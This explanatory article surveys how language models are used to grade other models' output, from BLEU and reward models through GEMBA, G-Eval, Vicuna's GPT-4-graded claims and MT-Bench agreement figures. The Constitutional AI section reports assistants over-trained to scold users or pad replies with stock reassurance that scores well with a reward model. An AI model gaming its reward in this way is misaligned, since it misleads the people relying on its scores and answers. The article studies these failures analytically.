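# Using language models to evaluate language models: from LLM-as-a-judge to agentic evaluation

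## How AI output was graded before language models did the grading

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. A short script can grade its answers to multiple-choice questions by comparing them with an answer key. Summaries, translations, essays and advice have no such key, and for many years researchers either paid people to grade them or used a formula that compared them with text written by a person. Since 2023, language models have taken over much of this work. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, compare or criticise the output of an AI system. A model-graded evaluation is any test scored by a model instead of a person or a fixed program.

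LLM judges are now common even where people still do some of the grading. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational-linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 that had used human raters on long texts, and half of them also used LLM judges. Most of the vocabulary for describing LLM judges comes from the grading methods that came before them, as do the measures used to test them.

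### Human raters

Raters can give a text a yes-or-no verdict, place it on a fixed scale (often 1 to 5), or read two texts and vote for the better one. For specialised material, researchers hire people with training in the subject (expert review). In Mei and colleagues' sample of papers, 26% used yes-or-no judgments, 22% pairwise votes, 22% agree-disagree scales and 21% some other numeric scale. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, still ranks human evaluation as the most reliable method for subjective qualities, but warns that cost and disagreement among raters limit its use.

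Human grading is expensive. For *RAVEL* (2026), a test of how well language models write, researchers hired 36 writing experts, paid $10 for each set of nine texts and had two people score every text, which comes to about $2.20 a text. At that rate, grading ten systems on 1,000 questions would cost about $22,000, and each new version of a system would add to the cost. Crowd workers are also too slow for a developer who changes a model daily.

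Researchers keep costs down by grading few samples. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers, and among those that reported the figures, the median study had three raters and 170 graded samples. None of the 284 used a power analysis, the standard way to calculate how many cases a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Raters also often disagree, sometimes by a lot. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers trained for half an hour and then scored model responses from 1 to 5, using a rubric (a written list of criteria) and a sample answer worth 5. The two people who scored each response gave it the same score 52.2% of the time. In 17.1% of cases their scores were more than two points apart, so one rater gave a 4 or 5 and the other gave a 1 or 2.

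Low agreement between raters can mean that the task is badly defined or that the texts do not differ in ways readers reliably notice, according to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020). The survey found that agreement on generated text usually falls below the level that most scales treat as acceptable. It also suggested that researchers may not always need to push for higher agreement, because there are many good ways to say the same thing.

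Averaging makes human judgments of text much more reliable. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in machine-written text. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), reached 0.90 on the overall quality of systems but was 0.37 on individual tokens (words or pieces of words). People can therefore rank systems reliably even when their individual markings are noisy, but that noise affects any test that compares an LLM judge with people one verdict at a time.

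### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two evaluators give the same verdict. One example is the widely quoted 2023 result that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. To check whether a judge is right, testers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct, usually because experts gave them or the answer is known.

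An agreement rate can flatter a useless judge. Suppose that people read 100 answers, pass 90 and fail 10, and that a judge passes all 100. The two agree on 90 answers, so agreement is 90%, yet the judge has caught none of the bad answers and need not have read any of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance if each evaluator kept its own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

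kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the chance that both pass an answer is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90, and the chance that both fail it is 0.10 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

A different judge might fail ten answers, including five of the ten that people failed. It would also agree with people on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement would be 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The two judges have the same agreement rate, even though this one finds half of the bad answers and the other finds none.

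Kappa reaches 1 when two evaluators always agree. The writing experts in *RAVEL* reached 0.71, which is high for this kind of work. Mei and colleagues also measured their own coders, who answered yes-or-no questions about the papers: they matched the lead researchers 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51. (A later passage of the same paper gives 73% and 0.54.)

Scores and rankings need a different measure, because a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Rank correlation measures whether two evaluators put items in the same order. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of items that both evaluators order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the evaluators order three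 out of four pairs the same way. Tau does not measure harshness, so a judge that gives every text two points less than people do can still have a tau of 1.

### Counting shared words

Formulas for grading text came mostly from machine translation. They measure how closely the machine's text (the candidate) resembles a reference, which is a good translation or summary written by a person. The two best-known are BLEU, used mainly for translation, and ROUGE, used mainly for summaries. Both count n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words.

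BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. BLEU calculates precision for several n-gram lengths, typically one to four words, pooling the counts over a whole test set. It then takes the geometric mean of these precisions and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. ROUGE mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate.

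The problem is that different words can have the same meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reference sentence, "people like foreign cars", and two candidates, one a fair paraphrase and the other about travel.

| Candidate | Single words shared | Two-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

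BLEU, computed on one- and two-word sequences, gives the paraphrase a score of 0 and the sentence about travel about 0.32. ROUGE on single words gives them 0.25 and 0.50, so both formulas score the wrong sentence higher.

Over a large test set, many such errors cancel out, as the errors of human raters do. On translation data from 2018, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU's scores for whole systems correlated with human judgments at 0.97 or better for six of the seven languages translated into English (Turkish was the exception, at 0.66). The correlation is much weaker for individual sentences. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) reported an average Kendall's tau of 0.32 between BLEU and human ratings on 2017 data. Ignoring ties, this means BLEU ordered about two in three pairs the way people did, compared with one in two expected by chance. The paper also cited repeated findings that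 word-overlap metrics do worst when the systems being compared are about equally good, which is when developers most need help choosing between them.

### Metrics that learn

The next step was to replace exact word matching with a comparison closer to meaning. BERTScore uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each word into a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends on the surrounding sentence. It matches each word in the candidate with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages into one score. A candidate can therefore get credit for using "imported" where the reference uses "foreign". BERTScore isn't trained on human ratings, which makes it fairly robust on new kinds of text.

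BLEURT learns from human ratings. Sellam and colleagues made about 6.5 million altered copies of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by blanking out words for a model to refill, translating text into another language and back, or dropping words at random. They trained BERT to predict how each copy differed from its original, then trained it further on human ratings of translations. A few thousand ratings can be enough. On the 2017 data, BLEURT's tau was 0.63, against 0.58 for the best version of BERTScore. *COMET* (2020) introduced a similar metric that works across languages, whereas BLEURT could grade only English output. As *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) explains, COMET reads the sentence in the original language as well as the reference, so it can compare the translation with both.

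These gains were large, but training a metric on human ratings introduced a new weakness, because the ratings cover only systems that existed when people gave them. Sellam and colleagues warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. The same concern applies to any grader that has to judge systems that are better than the ones it learned from.

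Chat assistants exposed a more basic problem with scoring output against a reference, because good answers to the same request can differ widely. One task in the test set from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. An excellent post may share hardly a sentence with any reference, in wording or in content, and similarity to a reference is then a poor measure of quality. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) observes that even learned metrics have trouble with qualities such as helpfulness and fairness.

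### Reward models

A reward model gives an answer a single numerical score without comparing it to a reference. To build one, developers show people a prompt and two answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a neural network on many of these preferences. In the usual form, if answers A and B receive the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible.

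Reward models graded open-ended text automatically before LLM judges became common. Developers mostly use them to train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers.

The classic reward model returns only a number, and its standard of quality is implicit in the past votes it was trained on. A developer who wants it to give more weight to accuracy and less to tone has to collect new votes and retrain it. An LLM judge takes its criteria in plain words, so a developer can change the standard by editing the text. It can also write out reasons for its verdict, which Zheng and colleagues counted among its main advantages, though those reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

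### The formats of judging

Zheng and colleagues described three ways to use an LLM judge, all of which have counterparts in human evaluation. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution, which helps in mathematics, where the judge might otherwise accept a wrong result. Developers can combine these formats, for instance by adding a correct solution to a pairwise comparison.

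Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading needs only one verdict per answer, but it can miss fine distinctions, and the same answer may get a different score when developers replace the judge with another model. Li and colleagues add list-wise judging, in which the judge ranks more than two candidates at once or selects the best of them.

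All of these formats assume that the output being graded is text. An agent is a language model that works through many steps, calling tools and changing files, databases or web pages. Its trajectory is the full record of a run: messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a refund, and the agent replies politely and clearly that it has made the payment, but the database shows no payment. A judge that reads only the reply would miss this, but a program check, a fixed test that scores a run without a model, can catch it by comparing the final database with the expected one. Even the full trajectory may not be enough. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decisive facts may be in files or live web pages that the trajectory does not capture.

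### Two senses of "beyond human capacity"

People often justify LLM judges by saying that AI output has outgrown human capacity to evaluate it. This claim can mean two things, and each needs different evidence.

One problem with human grading is volume, because there is more output than people can read. A rater can grade any single summary or chat reply, but nobody can afford to have people grade a million of them. Research practice shows signs of this pressure. Counts by Mei and colleagues imply that at EMNLP, a large computational-linguistics conference, the share of papers on long-form text that used human evaluation fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025, while the number of papers on long-form text rose from 355 to 912. When volume is the problem, people can still check a language-model judge. They label a random sample, measure how often the judge errs on it, and use statistical formulas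 to correct the judge's score on the rest.

The other meaning is that the output is too hard for people to judge, however little of it they have to read. A rater may face a long proof outside their field, or a change to a large program that might open a security hole. Collecting more human labels does not help, because the labels themselves are unreliable. Agreement with people then shows that the judge shares their opinion, which may be wrong. Suppose raters are right on 80% of a set of pass-or-fail questions and a judge is always right. The two agree on 80% of cases, so a tester who treats the raters' verdicts as the correct answers will measure a 20% error rate for the judge.

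Whether an output is too difficult to grade or only too expensive depends on who is judging and what help they have. An expert with a free week can settle questions that a crowd worker can't in five minutes, so the obstacle becomes paying for the expert's time. Some hard problems also have answers that are easy to verify. For example, an automated check can confirm that code passes its tests even if nobody on the team could have written it. Long agent trajectories tend to be both expensive and difficult to grade, because a reader may lack the time to follow several thousand steps and the knowledge to judge whether the agent did the right thing at some of them.

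## The first model-graded evaluations, 2022 to spring 2023

BLEURT and reward models had to be trained on human ratings before they could grade anything. By 2022, some language models could attempt a new task from written instructions alone. Anyone with access to one could give it a text and the grading instructions that researchers had long written for human raters, then ask for a score. Between December 2022 and May 2023, several groups tested whether these scores were any good.

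### Constitutional AI

One early use of model grading was in training. Teaching an assistant to avoid harmful answers usually took tens of thousands of human judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the human judgments of harmfulness with a model's. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

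In the first stage, an assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then prompted it to criticise each answer according to one of the principles and rewrite the answer in response. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate "feedback model" judged which was less harmful. The feedback model received both answers, labelled (A) and (B), with a randomly chosen principle for deciding between them. The researchers scaled the probabilities it assigned to the two letters so that they summed to 1. If (A) had a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, for example, they would record a preference of 0.75 for (A), so the data showed how strong each preference was. They produced 182,831 comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a reward model on the mixture.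 The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 217 of these pairs because models already chose the better answer in well over 90% of an older set. Their largest models were much more accurate when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human votes.

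Crowd workers also evaluated the finished assistants, making about 18,400 comparisons between 24 versions. They found the versions trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human votes. Part of that gap may come from a change in the instructions. Workers in this test had to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The human votes used for training were collected earlier, when workers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion.

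The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Step-by-step reasoning pushed the feedback model's probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Training for too long produced assistants that scolded users or added stock reassurance to most replies. A phrase such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" can score well with the reward model without adding anything to the answer.

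### GEMBA: grading translations with a prompt

Machine translation was a good place to test a prompted judge because the field already had large sets of expert ratings. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, reasoned that a model that can translate might also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. Their metric, GEMBA, is little more than a prompt. The model receives a source sentence and a translation, with or without a human reference, and scores the translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). A translation system's score is the average over all sentences.

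Kocmi and Federmann used data from WMT22, the 2022 round of an annual machine translation competition. Professional annotators had marked individual errors in translations from English into German, English into Russian and Chinese into English. Kocmi and Federmann published the first version of their paper in February 2023, before GPT-4 was released, and added GPT-4 in a revision. The table compares GEMBA with MetricX XXL, which won that year's metrics contest, and with two older methods.

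| Metric | Pairs of systems ordered as people ordered them | Kendall's tau for single segments, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4, with reference | 89.8% | 0.38 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4, no reference | 87.6% | 0.41 |
| MetricX XXL | 85.0% | 0.43 |
| COMET-22 | 83.9% | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 70.8% | 0.14 |

GEMBA ranked whole systems better than any other metric, even without a reference translation, but it was slightly behind the best trained metrics on single segments. Kocmi and Federmann suspected that ties were part of the reason. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave about 60% of all segments a score of exactly 95. Two translations with the same score can't be ranked, but average scores still differ between systems because better systems get more 95s.

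The method failed with weaker models. GPT-2 and the smallest version of GPT-3 did not return usable scores, and the next two sizes of GPT-3 did about as well as random guessing. GPT-3.5 was the first to give useful results, but its accuracy could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Without references, GPT-3.5-turbo ordered 87.6% of system pairs correctly when the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100 under one set of guidelines, and 62.0% when it asked for one of five quality labels.

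GEMBA still works well, though as before, its performance depends on the model behind it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used it to find bad machine translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It was the best reference-free signal tested. GEMBA gave a translation with a major error, as labelled by the author, a worse score than one without in about 92% of possible pairings. But a reviewer who read only the worst-scoring 10% of translations would have found 47.3% of the major errors.

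### GPTScore: probability as a measure of quality

A language model can also grade a text without answering any question about it. These models work by assigning a probability to each possible next token, so a developer can measure how likely a model would have been to write a given text itself. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, used this as a measure of quality:

GPTScore = Σ w_t × log p(token t | earlier tokens, instructions, source text)

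The weights w_t were equal for all tokens. Suppose a summary has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.1, so with weights of 1 the summary's score is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. A second summary with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores about −4.6, so the first is rated higher.

To grade a different quality, the developer changes the instructions. For fluency, the developer asks for "a fluent and grammatical summary", and the score measures how well the existing summary fits that request. Fu and colleagues tried 19 models on 37 datasets covering 22 qualities, from factual accuracy to how interesting a reply was. Including a definition of the quality generally made the scores more reliable, and adding a few worked examples helped further.

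The method assumes that good text is likely text, which is only roughly true, since dull, predictable sentences are also likely. In most settings, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model tuned on human feedback, was a worse grader than the older text-davinci-001, and Fu and colleagues could not explain why.

### G-Eval, step by step

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, asked the model for a grade directly, as Kocmi and Federmann had, but with a more elaborate procedure. To grade the coherence of a news summary, for example, it works like this:

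1. The developer writes a short introduction to the task and a definition of the criterion. For coherence, the definition requires a summary to build from sentence to sentence into an organised whole, and sets a scale of 1 to 5.
2. The model turns this into a list of evaluation steps. For coherence it wrote three: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and in a logical order, and assign a score.
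3. The developer puts the introduction, criterion, steps, article and summary into one prompt, which ends with a form containing a blank after "Coherence". The model fills in the blank with a number.
4. The developer calculates the average of the possible grades, weighting each one by the probability that the model assigns to it.

The last step deals with the problem of ties. Models usually return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and one grade tends to dominate. Suppose that the model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.1, grade 4 a probability of 0.6 and grade 5 a probability of 0.3. The score is then

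0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

Another summary might also have 4 as its most likely grade, but with a probability of 0.3 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 5. It would score 3.8, so the two summaries would no longer tie. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and counted the grades. Two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s would give the first summary's score of 4.2.

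The G-Eval paper tested its method on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Its main measure was Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation on the same scale as Kendall's tau. The table gives the average correlation over the four qualities.

| Method | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
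| ROUGE-L | 0.165 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 |
| GPTScore with GPT-3.5 | 0.417 |
| UniEval, a smaller trained evaluator | 0.474 |
| GPT-4 with a bare request for a score | 0.479 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the generated steps | 0.500 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the weighting | 0.502 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 |

Most of the improvement came from the change of model. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised G-Eval's correlation by 0.113, while G-Eval's full procedure added 0.035 over a bare request to GPT-4. With the same GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, GPTScore did slightly better than G-Eval, even though Fu and colleagues had found that model a poor choice for GPTScore. The best correlation on this test was 0.514, which still left plenty of disagreement with human raters over individual summaries.

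Liu and colleagues also tested whether G-Eval was biased towards machine-written text, using news summaries by freelance writers and GPT-3.5 that people had already compared. G-Eval gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even in the group where people preferred the freelancers' work. The human annotators barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the test couldn't show how large the bias was. Liu and colleagues were particularly concerned about using such scores as a training signal, because a model might then learn to meet its own evaluation criteria instead of people's.

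### Comparisons with teachers and crowd workers

Chiang and Lee (2023) compared people and models more directly in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* They hired three English teachers to rate 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The teachers scored grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt from 1 to 5. Four language models received the same stories, instructions and questions.

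The teachers rated the human stories higher on all four qualities, as did text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. The two weaker models showed no clear preference. An earlier study had found that crowd workers couldn't tell the two kinds of story apart, so Chiang and Lee considered text-davinci-003 a more convincing story evaluator than crowd workers.

The graders' scores differed greatly. For likability, the teachers gave human stories an average of 3.78 and GPT-2 stories 2.59. ChatGPT gave them 2.44 and 1.59, so it scored the human stories lower than the teachers scored GPT-2's. It also gave lower scores to violent or rude stories, and sometimes declined to rate likability because it could not feel enjoyment. Chiang and Lee argued that such differences do no harm if the same grader assesses every system. That holds only if the grader is equally strict with all of them, which the G-Eval result gives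 some reason to doubt.

Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Kendall's tau between the teachers and text-davinci-003 ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. At 0.12, ignoring ties, the teachers and the model ordered only 56% of story pairs the same way. The teachers often disagreed with each other too. All three gave the same score for the likability of human-written stories only 9.5% of the time, so no grader could have closely matched such noisy ratings.

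Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, compared ChatGPT with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers at labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by stance on a US internet law. Labeling, like grading AI output, requires applying written criteria to a text. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker.

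Trained political science students supplied the gold labels, and Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy at deciding whether a text was relevant ranged from 83% on tweets by members of Congress to 59% on a set of tweets from 2023, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The study also found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at its default setting, compared with 79% for two trained students and 56% for two crowd workers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the students reached their answers separately, while two runs of one model share the same training and can repeat the same mistakes every time.

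Other comparisons also favoured the models, though not always by as much. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) cites work by He and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three labelling tasks and matched them on the other two.

### OpenAI Evals

Developers outside research also needed to test their products, and OpenAI offered them Evals, an open-source framework with ready-made templates. The basic templates use ordinary code to compare an answer with the correct one. This works for a question such as what year Barack Obama was first elected president, where the code only has to look for "2008". The model-graded templates have a language model judge the answer. To test whether a model can write a funny joke, for example, a second prompt tells the judge to reason about whether the joke is funny and then answer yes or no, and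 a final "yes" counts as a pass.

OpenAI's guide to the framework warns that model grading "will have an error rate" and tells developers to check it against human evaluation before using it at scale. The guide also recommends grading with a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

The guide's main example shows how convenience can come at the expense of accuracy. It uses 194 questions to test whether a model can write database queries, and another model judges the queries by reading them, without running them. The example comes with a disclaimer that the judge may reject correct queries or accept wrong ones. A program could have run each query and compared the results with the expected ones.

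### Vicuna and "90%* ChatGPT quality"

On 30 March 2023, The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, announced Vicuna, a chatbot that had cost about $300 to train. They fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In the announcement's title, they credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT Quality", a figure based entirely on GPT-4's grading.

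The Vicuna team used GPT-4 both to write the test questions and to grade the answers. They prompted it for varied, difficult questions and chose ten in each of eight categories, including role-play, estimation problems, coding and mathematics. They then collected answers from Vicuna and four other chatbots. For each question, they gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer and one other chatbot's answer in a single prompt, and GPT-4 scored each out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The team added up the scores over all 80 questions.

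| Rival | Vicuna's total against that rival | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 638.0 | 693.0 |
| Bard | 655.5 | 664.0 |
| Alpaca-13B | 704.0 | 583.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 694.0 | 513.0 |

The "90%" refers to the ratio of Vicuna's 638.0 points to ChatGPT's 693.0, which is 92%. It is not the share of questions on which Vicuna did as well as ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%.

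Such a ratio also depends on how generous the judge is. If GPT-4 had scored every answer four points lower, the gap between the two chatbots would have been the same, but Vicuna's total would have been 85% of ChatGPT's. With GPT-4's actual scores, the same calculation gives plain LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90% of the questions.

In the table, Vicuna's total ranged from 638.0 to 704.0 depending on which rival's answers appeared beside its own. That 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. The scores measured how Vicuna compared with a particular rival, so totals from different rows are not comparable.

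The Vicuna Team noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", and their post included no human ratings to check GPT-4's other verdicts. In a footnote to the title, they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said that more rigorous work was needed. Members of the team did some of that work in the MT-Bench paper, which compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones.

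## The claim of over 80% agreement with people, June 2023

The widely quoted figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people comes from the MT-Bench paper, published in June 2023. Zheng and colleagues reported that people agreed with each other about as often. The figure leaves out every comparison that either side declared a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 and people agreed about two-thirds of the time.

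### The questions and the voters

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, wrote ten questions by hand for each of eight categories: writing, role-play, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. It chose the categories by studying what people typed into its public chatbot site (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

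One mathematics question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The follow-up asks for a value of x that makes f(x) zero. Since f(2) is 0, a chatbot that gets the first part right already has the answer to the second. The follow-up to the Hawaii travel question asks the chatbot to rewrite its post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

Six chatbots answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They form 15 pairs, so there were 1,200 possible comparisons of first answers and another 1,200 of follow-up answers.

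The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, to compare the answers. They paid $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, and collected around 3,000 votes. The instructions, which were similar to those in GPT-4's prompt, told voters to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Voters were also asked to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution.

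GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and the researchers recorded inconsistent verdicts as a tie. For follow-up questions, they put both complete conversations into one prompt. They had tried splitting the turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the two chatbots. In one case, a user asked for a plan based on "your second example", and GPT-4 marked a chatbot down for not using the other chatbot's second example.

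The second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's public site. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous chatbots answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better one before seeing their names. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that introduced the site, reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. The total reached around 30,000 after a month. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes on single questions, which covered nine chatbots and came from 2,114 IP addresses.

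These votes covered a wider range of questions than MT-Bench, because visitors asked whatever they liked. But nobody checked whether the visitors could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Each visitor also voted only on their own conversation, so the data can't show how often visitors would have agreed with one another.

### What "agreement" measures

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement between two types of judge, such as GPT-4 and human voters, as the probability that two judges, one chosen at random from each type, gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among people, the two judges are different people who voted on the same question.

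This definition can make a model look better than people even if it finds nothing that people missed. Suppose each question has two answers, and 80% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random both prefer it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both prefer the other answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

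In the paper's best-known comparison, which excludes ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first answers, and people agreed with each other on 81%. This difference is small for the amount of data. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the margins of error would be about 2.4 percentage points for the first figure and 3.5 for the second.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers measured how often GPT-4 and individual people matched the majority vote. Without ties, GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time and individual people 90%. With ties, the figures were 67% and 81%. This measure favours people, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The earlier measure, on which GPT-4 came out ahead, favoured GPT-4.

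How agreement is defined can matter even more where experts disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

### What happens to the ties

The table gives both versions of the results, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Data | GPT-4 and people | People among themselves |
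|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first answers, without ties | 85% (859) | 81% (479) |
| MT-Bench, first answers, with ties | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) |
| MT-Bench, follow-up answers, without ties | 85% (864) | 82% (474) |
| MT-Bench, follow-up answers, with ties | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) |
| Chatbot Arena, without ties | 87% (1,944) | not measured |
| Chatbot Arena, with ties | 64% (3,066) | not measured |

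Random guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them, so GPT-4 did much better than chance either way.

The figures for first answers show what the exclusion removes. Of 1,343 comparisons, 859 remain. In the other 484, or 36% of the total, the person called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The paper doesn't give the agreement on these cases, but the published percentages imply it:

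- all comparisons: 0.66 × 1,343 ≈ 886 agreements
- comparisons without ties: 0.85 × 859 ≈ 730 agreements
- excluded comparisons: 886 − 730 = 156 agreements, and 156 / 484 ≈ 32%

Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be from about 30% to 35%. In these cases GPT-4 and the person could agree only if both had a tie. In the other two-thirds, one picked a winner and the other did not.

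People also disagreed with each other on most of the 242 comparisons excluded from the human figures, where the same calculation gives about 27% agreement. Many of these comparisons were probably between answers close in quality, and ignoring them may matter little to a developer who only wants to know which chatbot is better overall. But they make up more than a third of the data, so a developer who relies on individual verdicts can't ignore them.

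Leaving out ties also helps inconsistent judges. Claude-v1 often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and each change was counted as a tie. For first answers in MT-Bench, only 648 of its 1,341 comparisons with people remained without ties. On those, it agreed with people 85% of the time, the same as GPT-4. With ties included, Claude-v1's agreement fell to 54%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

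The pattern was the same in the Arena data. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Zheng and colleagues noted that the three judges had similar agreement with people when they gave a clear verdict, and that GPT-4's advantage was giving clear verdicts more often.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) recalculated the results on 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes each, keeping the ties. GPT-4 matched the majority vote 67.1% of the time, and people matched it 82.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 between GPT-4 and people and 0.48 among people. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with people moderately less than another person would have. Both values were far below 0.8, which the paper took as the usual standard for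 good agreement.

### Easy pairs and close rivals

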